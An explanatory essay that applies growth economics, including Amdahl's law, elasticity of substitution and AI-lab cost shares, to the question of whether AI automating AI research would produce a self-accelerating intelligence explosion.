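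Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI has fully automated research, assuming that the ordinary model predicts an explosion:

- If the capacity for parallel work grows at least as fast as research inputs, the explosion happens as the ordinary model predicts.
- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
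- If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

In this model, an r above 1 in historical data is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. If the other inputs are fixed, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, because a limit on parallel work can only weaken the loop.

More chips cannot fully remove the limit. Each experiment includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not necessarily shorten any of them. Faster chips would shorten them. A laboratory also cannot skip the sequence by trying every possible model at the same time. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store.

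The researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. This may be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can share code and records of experiments immediately. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together, but sees no reason to think the number becomes unlimited. Developers might also train copies to think more differently from one another than the members of a human team of the same size do, although today's copies are much more alike.

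Nobody has measured how quickly the capacity for parallel work improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the limit on parallel work can move. Trammell has shown that the usual forecasts leave out this variable, but without such tests he hasn't shown that it will make much difference.

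### How many agents one researcher can direct

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert uses Amdahl's law to make a similar argument about current AI agents. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can still get more done with 30 or 40 agents, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

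Supervision can set a stricter limit than the fixed part of a program does. If each agent needs ten minutes of a researcher's attention a day, a researcher who works eight hours can direct at most 48 agents. Running 400 agents would not help unless each needed less attention. Gustafson's reply does not apply here because supervision grows with the number of agents.

AI systems could do the supervising instead, but Lambert thinks they will soon meet the same problem, because a supervising model also has to come up with enough different and worthwhile tasks. He offers no measurements, however, and his numbers of agents are for people using present tools. Trammell's points about copies that share knowledge suggest that an AI supervisor could handle far more agents than a person can. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest while people still choose the goals.

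He also describes a limit that better supervision would not remove. The largest experiments are so expensive that a company's leaders must decide which to fund, and he expects people to keep that role even if AI does most of the technical work. He considers this a smaller source of delay than the others.

### More code but few more releases

Software development offers some evidence of how much a gain in one stage of work raises final output. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who were active at the same time the year before.

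The tools belonged to three generations. Code completion suggests the next lines as a developer types. Supervised agents edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return the finished changes. The table shows how much each outcome had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main version.

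| Outcome | Code completion | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times as many |

Commits rose by about 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions people can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. For comparison, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 33 percent if a quarter of the work becomes free and the rest stays the same. The study did not measure cost shares, so the similar figures do not mean that writing code is a quarter of the work.

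The comparison between 180 and 30 percent slightly exaggerates the gap. The figure for commits includes work by autonomous agents, but these agents could not publish releases, so the study did not estimate their effect on releases. Without them, commits still rose by about 140 percent. The estimate for releases also covers a much smaller group, the developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool.

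Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. To test this, Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Docker, a widely used programming tool without AI. These developers' commits settled about 23 percent above their earlier level. Docker may have made them more productive, so the true bias is probably smaller. Even a 23 percent bias could not explain most of the rise in commits, but it would matter much more for the 30 percent rise in releases.

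Demirer and colleagues also found that three of four large software marketplaces had more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them. Either way, there was another limit after the developers had finished their work.

AI laboratories avoid some of these limits because they can use a better training method internally without publishing it or finding customers. But they still have to check that the method works, combine it with other changes and test it at scale, and faster programming does not automatically speed up those stages.

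The figures also reflect how developers organised their work at the time. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that many current workflows date from before AI. Demirer suggests smaller teams and more staff for the stages that hold up releases. This would spend the savings from cheaper code on the scarce input, as the budget version of Amdahl's law assumes. The study's model also implies that a modest improvement in review can raise output more than a large improvement in writing code, because a gain in review passes through fewer later stages.

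## Whether abundant AI labour can replace scarce inputs

If a laboratory had 100 times as much AI labour but no additional chips, the AI workers could plan experiments more carefully, so that the laboratory learned more from each one and needed fewer. Abundant labour would then make up for scarce chips, and research could grow well beyond the ceiling in Amdahl's law. But if every idea needed the same experiments however carefully the workers planned them, most of the extra workers would have nothing useful to do.

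### The elasticity of substitution

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 0.5 percent more chips per worker if σ is 0.5, and about 2 percent more if σ is 2.

When σ is below 1, this switch is too small to offset the change in prices, so the input that has become relatively more expensive takes a larger share of the budget. Economists call the inputs *complements*. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and the one that has become relatively cheaper gains share. When σ is 1, the shares stay the same.

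Economists often assume that σ is the same at all quantities, which leads to the constant-elasticity production function:

research effort = (s × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s) × K^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is the amount of effective labour and K is the amount of all other inputs, both set to 1 at the start, and s is labour's initial share of costs. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^s × K^(1 − s). As σ approaches zero, it becomes the smaller of L and K, so research needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

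Suppose that labour has a 30 percent share, that AI makes it 100 times as effective, and that the quantities of all other inputs stay the same. With σ = 0.5, both exponents in the formula equal −1:

research effort = 1 ÷ (0.3/100 + 0.7) = 1.42

At σ = 0.5, the production function is exactly Amdahl's formula. If 1/L is the time labour takes to do its part of a job, the function adds up the times of the parts. At σ = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 2, so research effort is (0.3 × 10 + 0.7)², or 13.7.

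| σ | Labour 2 times as effective | Labour 100 times as effective | Labour's share of cost after the 100-fold gain | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.4% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 3.98 | 30% | None |
| 2 | 1.26 | 13.7 | 81% | None |

The cost shares are based on the assumption that labour is paid what its last unit adds to research. With fixed proportions, extra labour adds nothing, so the price of labour and its cost share fall to zero. The budget example in the previous section also used fixed proportions, but research rose 1.42-fold because the laboratory could spend its savings on more of the other inputs, which it cannot do here.

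Any σ below 1 limits how far labour alone can raise research effort, but the limit can be very high. At σ = 0.9, unlimited labour could raise research effort almost 25-fold.

With a fixed number of chips, the feedback loop accelerates while r × s is above 1, so it depends on how labour's share, s, changes as AI labour grows. If σ is below 1, s falls towards zero and the loop eventually fades, however high r is. If σ is exactly 1, s stays at 30 percent, so r would have to exceed 3.3. If σ is above 1, s rises towards 100 percent, so any r above 1 is eventually enough for the loop to accelerate.

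Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive equivalent conditions. They find that when σ is below 1, the loop could explode only if improvements became easier to find as technology advanced (a negative β). But a human staff of fixed size could then produce an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Why economists expect weak links to slow growth

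In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what became known as the "cost disease". When productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow industries make up a growing share of the economy. Suppose half of a country's workers make furniture and half teach, and people want furniture and lessons in fixed proportions. If furniture workers become twice as productive, a third of the workforce can make the furniture while two-thirds teach, and the country gets 33 percent more of both. A second doubling adds only 20 percent, with four-fifths of the workforce now teaching. Even if furniture needed no labour and everyone taught, the country would produce only twice as much of both as it did originally.

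Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to AI. They assume that production needs many different tasks, that these tasks are complements, and that machines improve much faster at some than at others. So as machines make the easy tasks cheap, growth depends more and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They state this as fact in their draft, but in a later abstract Aghion and colleagues write only that it "may be" so.

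Machines have improved at very different rates. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest computers became more than 100 billion times as fast between 1943 and 2016. Power plants became only modestly more efficient, and physics limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. Economic growth did not speed up as computers did.

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

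The conclusion depends most on the premise that tasks are complements, and the evidence for that premise is indirect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that puts the average σ between capital and labour at 0.3. It also cites newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Companies can respond to prices by moving whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks, for which they use 0.3.

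They also point to the share of American private business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent since 2000, even as computing power has become vastly cheaper and more abundant. This is how complements behave, but the share had risen from about 3.7 percent in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. The model of Aghion and colleagues can explain both periods, because in it the share falls as machines get cheaper at tasks they already do and rises as they take over new ones.

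Aghion and colleagues offer another argument that people and machines are complements. If σ were above 1 in research, people would not be a necessary input, and building ordinary machines would produce explosive growth even without AI. No such explosion has happened, which suggests that σ has been no higher than 1, but AI could change that. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, agree that capital and labour are not substitutes today. Their central question is whether AI will make machines such close substitutes for people that machines alone can drive growth.

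### Taking over more tasks

As in the budget example, machines can raise output most by learning new tasks. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally between ten tasks, which research needs in fixed proportions. If machines take over five of the tasks and do as much of each as research needs, 20 researchers instead of 10 can work on each remaining task, and research output doubles.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating a constant share of the tasks that people still do each year raises the long-run growth rate but does not make growth accelerate forever. People remain the scarce input even as their share of the work shrinks towards zero. If machines take over 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year, for example, the number of researchers per remaining task grows by 11 percent a year.

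Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines and workers had improved as much as they actually did, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is preliminary and relies partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks companies automated each year.

The disagreement between economists and AI optimists is therefore partly about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to weak links. For example, economic growth rises to 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

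Complete automation would change the argument. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, once machines do every research task, research effort grows with the number of machines, and better technology helps produce more machines. Technology then becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1, which is the same as r above 1 because λ is 1 in their model. If σ is below 1, people remain a limit until machines do every task, but if σ is 1, an explosion can come earlier, once machines do a large enough fraction of the tasks.

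Nearly complete automation could still bring large gains, even if the few tasks that still need people rule out infinite growth. If those tasks account for 1 percent of costs and everything else becomes free, output can rise up to 100-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 7-fold at σ = 0.3.

Complete automation does not remove every limit either. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing for ideas, where AI may replace the fishermen but does not change how many fish are left in the pond. Even if AI made most tasks almost infinitely productive, progress could still be limited by physical processes that it cannot speed up. In AI research, the most important of these may be experiments.

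### Labour and computing power at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, and ask whether a fixed amount of experimental compute would hold it back. To estimate σ between labour and research compute, they collected data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover 2014 to 2024.

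Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly companies responded by using more of it per employee. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions. In the worked example, a 100-fold increase in labour would raise research effort about 17-fold if σ were 2.58 and not at all if it were zero.

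The same history can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff the same size while wages rise 8-fold relative to the price of computing power, and it responds by using 64 times as much computing power for research. Since 64 is 8 squared, σ appears to be 2.

If the laboratory's largest training runs also become 64 times as large, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each one costs 8 times as much relative to wages. Yet the laboratory has not replaced any experiments with additional staff, so σ appears to be zero. The disagreement is about whether researchers' experiments must grow with the largest models.

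Whitfill and Wu see a reason to doubt the higher estimate. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but doing so changes it completely.

The lower estimate also has a weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio changed.

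Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they found 2.30 for raw computing power and −0.01 for experiments. Calculating the price of computing power differently reduced the higher estimate to 0.89. They describe the results of all these checks as "qualitatively similar", but this last change moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. At 0.89, a 100-fold increase in labour would still triple research effort in the worked example, but no amount of labour could increase it more than about 20-fold.

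Both estimates have other problems. Whitfill and Wu had to infer many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff counts include people who do not do research. Their method also assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, which a shortage of chips could prevent. The study shows how much the choice of model matters, but it covers only four companies and does not establish whether labour can replace compute.

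### Ways around a shortage of computing power

In a Forethought article, Eth and Davidson argue that a large AI workforce could find ways around a fixed supply of chips. Better algorithms, for example, could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

More efficient algorithms help if experiments of a given size remain useful, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm makes experiments and full training runs more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same.

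Researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. A laboratory with enough computing power for one full-size experiment could instead run 1,000 small ones that each use a thousandth as much.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed improvement of this kind changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. The laboratory gets 1,000 times as many experiments once, and a growing AI workforce then runs short of them again. To prevent that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The GPT-4 result also concerns one planned model's performance. It may be harder to predict whether a new algorithm will keep its advantage at large scale, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important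 improvements help much less in small models.

Choosing experiments more carefully is probably the most direct way to replace computing power with labour. AI researchers could look for bugs before an experiment starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and compare that result with everything else the laboratory has learned. Eth and Davidson expect abundant labour to make experiments considerably more informative.

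More careful checking by AI can save only the compute that laboratories now waste. If bugs and poor choices use up half of a laboratory's experimental compute, removing all of them doubles the number of useful experiments. Larger gains would require AI to work out from theory what researchers now learn by testing. The NanoGPT agents had not reached that point, since experiments still made up most of their costs.

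AI can also write more efficient code, so that the same chips finish more experiments. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program suggests that the gains can be very large when the original code is inefficient. But companies have already optimised the code for their largest models. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. The maximum speed of the chips also limits further gains.

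Another option is to rely more on the methods Eth and Davidson suggest for avoiding long training runs, such as better prompts, tools and short additional training, because these also need less computing power. Nobody knows how long these methods would keep bringing gains without better underlying models. Eth and Davidson also note that additional training is becoming longer and more important, so it may become a less reliable way to save computing power.

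They acknowledge that a laboratory relying on these methods may progress more slowly than one with all the chips it wanted. This is one reason their estimate of r for a fixed number of chips ranges from 0.5 to 2. They expect a value near 0.5 if progress requires large experiments, and a higher one if prompts and tools can achieve a lot.

### From small changes to a hundredfold increase

Small changes in labour are of little use for estimating σ, because their effect depends almost entirely on labour's cost share. In the worked example, making labour 10 percent more effective raises research effort by about 3 percent whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. No measurement of AI research is precise enough to tell these cases apart from a change this small, although the results differ enormously once labour becomes 100 times as effective.

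The production function also assumes that σ is constant, which may not be true of real research. The first extra workers might save computing power by removing obvious waste, leaving little for later ones to save. In that case σ would be lower for a large increase in labour than for a small one. It could instead be higher, because a laboratory with abundant labour would have time and good reason to develop entirely different ways of doing research.

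Whitfill and Wu studied a period when computing power became cheaper and companies used more of it per employee. But they ask about a future in which a sudden abundance of AI workers, sharing a fixed set of chips, would leave each worker with far less. AI researchers ten years ago made progress with much less computing power than researchers have now, but they were also working on much smaller models. How encouraging their example is depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

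Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which would avoid many of the problems with company data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for this approach in an Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

A trial could give research teams the same problem and the same chips, but different numbers of AI agents. If labour again had a 30 percent share, ten times as many agents would raise research effort 1.4-fold at σ = 0.5, 2-fold at σ = 1 and 2.7-fold at σ = 2, which are large enough differences to measure. A small gain could also mean that the agents duplicated each other's work. To check, the researchers could give other teams ten times as many agents and chips. If those teams progressed much faster, chips were the limit. Otherwise, duplication would be the likelier explanation.

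Trials would need the least computing power if they used small models, as the NanoGPT speedrun does. They could show how well labour replaces computing power at that scale, but researchers would still need some large training runs to find out whether the resulting improvements work in the most powerful models.

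## Cost shares in AI production and the strength of the loop today

Until someone runs such trials, company spending is the best evidence on how much each input contributes to AI research. If a company buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, an input's cost share equals its elasticity. With complete accounts, we could therefore estimate how much research gains when AI makes one kind of work cheaper, but AI companies have published only partial accounts.

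### Staff, chips and energy

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full cost of developing four language models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, and excluding it lowers the staff portion to between 19 and 33 percent.

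For three of the models, Cottier and colleagues took the list of contributors from the research paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. They valued a year of full-time work at about $330,000. They estimated the cost of computing power by multiplying the cost of the final training run by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments.

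For hardware, "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" counts only the value lost during use. It estimates that the hardware for training GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and energy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. If computing and energy costs doubled, a staff share of 40 percent would fall to 25 percent.

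### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models. The estimate relies on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September, before the year ended. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI spread some of its research costs over two years. If it spread them over three, the total would be $6 billion.

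According to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), only about $500 million of this went to final training runs. The most important run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumes used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research computing.

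Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs made up 22.6 percent of those costs at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent.

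A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments because it can copy methods that already work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether it is right.

The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

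OpenAI's figures are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's planned spending on computing power in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI has not published how it divides that sum.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research computing power the company uses to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI does not give the share itself. It must have started at 1 percent or less, since no share can exceed 100 percent, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. OpenAI cautions that such figures show how much its staff use AI and do not by themselves measure research progress.

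| Input | What is public | What is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 29–49% of the cost of four models | The current share, and how many staff do research |
| Final training runs | 10–23% of research computing costs at three companies | The share at most other companies |
| Experiments and other research computing | The remaining 77–90% at the same companies | The split between experiments, data generation and unreleased models |
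| Inference compute for research | A 100-fold rise in the share for coding at OpenAI | The share itself, at any company |
| Data | The approximate revenue of some suppliers | How much AI companies spend |

### Amdahl's law and the staff share

Cunningham and colleagues cite Cottier and colleagues' estimate of a staff share of about one third, which may now be too high for a large company. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model's total computing cost was at most four times that of its final training run, but in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computing as on final training runs. If OpenAI had 2,000 research staff that year at $330,000 each, they would have cost $660 million, or about 12 percent of its spending on staff and research computing. If they were paid three times as much, the share would be 28 percent.

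Amdahl's formula shows how much a company could gain if AI made all staff work cheaper and the company spent the savings on more research at the old prices.

| Staff share of research costs | Research if staff work becomes 4 times cheaper | Research if staff work becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.10 times as much | 1.14 times as much |
| One third | 1.33 times as much | 1.50 times as much |
| 49% | 1.58 times as much | 1.96 times as much |

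If σ were 1, meaning that labour could replace computing power more easily than the formula assumes, a fourfold gain at a staff share of one third would raise research effort 1.59-fold with a fixed supply of chips.

AI can also reduce computing costs, which make up the rest of the budget. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, autonomously contributed to several improvements in how efficiently its models run. These gains apply to a much larger share of costs than gains in staff work do, but they help research only if the company uses the freed chips for research rather than to serve customers.

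### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers:

strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The last two numbers together make up m, so the loop accelerates on its own if the product is above 1.

One estimate of the return to research divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency, staff numbers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year. Research effort is an average of its inputs weighted by their shares of cost, so if every input triples, effort triples whatever the weights are. The estimate therefore doesn't require the cost shares, which are unpublished, and comes to ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1.

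Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Across many models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would add about 7 points a year. The usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add another 9 or 10, but a loop without outside growth would not get those points.

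Nobody has measured the remaining number, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1

response > 0.154

Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic about 15 percent more productive.

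At this threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort. With a return to research of 1, the doubled effort completes the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last.

### An estimate of 9 percent

To roughly estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, so they assume a productivity gain of zero for the earlier model.

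The later figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

strength = 1 × ln(4)/16 × 6.5 = 0.56

The loop would then have little more than half the strength required to reach the threshold. If λ were 1 and outside inputs stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35 percent longer than the one before. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to raise research effort nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points.

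Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. Cunningham and colleagues report lower gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, from a METR survey of technical workers in May 2026. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

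The table applies the calculation to each of these figures. It also varies the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of this growth from 2.5-fold for large training runs to tenfold for the whole process of producing a model. All the rows assume that the gain built up over the same 16 points, although the people in METR's survey may have used other models.

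| Gain from AI | Gain per point | Strength at 2.5-fold growth | Strength at threefold growth | Strength at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR survey, low) | 2% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times (METR survey, high) | 4% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times (Anthropic poll) | 9% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times (Anthropic merged code) | 14% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Two cases in the last column pass the threshold, but the column's assumptions do not fit together well. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and each doubling added 4.5 points, better algorithms alone would add about 15 points a year. But Claude took well over a year to gain 16 points from better algorithms and larger training runs combined. If efficiency did grow that fast, each doubling would have to add fewer points, which would lower the strength of the loop.

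### Assumptions that could move the estimate

Amdahl's law could greatly lower the estimated strength of the loop. The Anthropic poll asked staff about their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues note that research effort should rise by less than staff output because labour is only one of its inputs. If staff account for a third of costs, a fourfold gain in their work raises research effort 1.33-fold under Amdahl's formula, and the strength falls from 0.56 to 0.12. With σ at 1, it falls only to 0.19.

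The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If AI made research 1.3 times as productive over the first ten points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six, each of those six points would have added 21 percent, giving a strength of 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

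Anthropic's staff rated Mythos Preview, but the 16-point figure is for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview may be more capable, since it scored 77.8 percent on a programming test in OpenAI's comparison, against 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain per point would be 7 percent and the loop's strength would be 0.45.

The estimated return to research of 1 could be too low or too high. The estimate of efficiency growth comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while the figures for staff and chips mostly come from later years. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the return was higher than 1. The return could also be lower, because inference compute for research has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. Suppose it accounted for 5 percent of costs and grew 100-fold in a year while the other inputs tripled.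 Research effort would then grow about 3.6-fold, and the return would be 0.86 unless efficiency also grew faster.

The response of 6.5 would be too high if better algorithms help less than larger training runs do. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they might help less, because the most important past improvements helped mainly at large scale. If training compute stopped growing, doubling efficiency might add much less than 4.5 points, and the threshold would rise.

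Cunningham and colleagues also assume that AI labour and human labour find improvements equally well for the same effective effort. The NanoGPT agents are a reason to doubt this, because they soon ran out of improvements they could find.

Another omission works in the opposite direction. Better AI can make models cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that the strength of this loop adds to that of the main one. If the main loop had a strength of 0.56, this one would need to supply 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Running costs are falling fast enough to matter. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. But running more AI researchers adds little if the extra ones find few further improvements, as in METR's NanoGPT tests.

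The index may also cover too wide a range of capabilities, since a loop needs only the *narrow* ones that help with AI research. An AI company could train a model that was much better at speeding up code but hardly better at anything else. Research effort would then rise sharply for each point gained on the index, and algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in *broad* capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

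### A check from the cost of running AI researchers

Cost shares provide a second route to the missing number. If AI labour is a mixture of the quality and the number of AI researchers, the response of research effort to capability is:

response = γ × inference compute's share of research costs

Here γ (gamma) measures how much one more index point is worth in additional copies of the same model. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. With a return to research of 1 and γ at 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if inference compute took at least 51 percent of research spending. With γ at 0.15, the loop would fall just short even if inference compute took all of it.

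Coding inference used at most 1 percent of OpenAI's research computing at the start of 2026. At that share, the loop's strength from coding inference would have been no more than 0.02, far below the 0.56 from the Anthropic poll. The two companies may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

One explanation for the gap is that the cost-share formula applies only if a company already uses the best mix of inputs. A company that increases AI labour's share of costs 100-fold in six months was probably using much too little of it before, so the earlier share understated how much extra AI labour would have helped. Another is that a better model can take over kinds of work that no number of copies of an older model could do. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The gap shows that the available figures only weakly constrain the strength of the loop.

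### Other signs of AI's contribution

Anthropic has measured how much of its research work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Suppose that this work had previously taken 26 percent of staff costs, that staff made up a third of research spending, and that AI did the work at no cost. The savings would pay for about 9 percent more research.

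The true effect could be smaller because some of AI's work would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of such work, so although they were useful, they did not save four years of research. The effect could also be larger if AI's work removed delays that held up everyone else.

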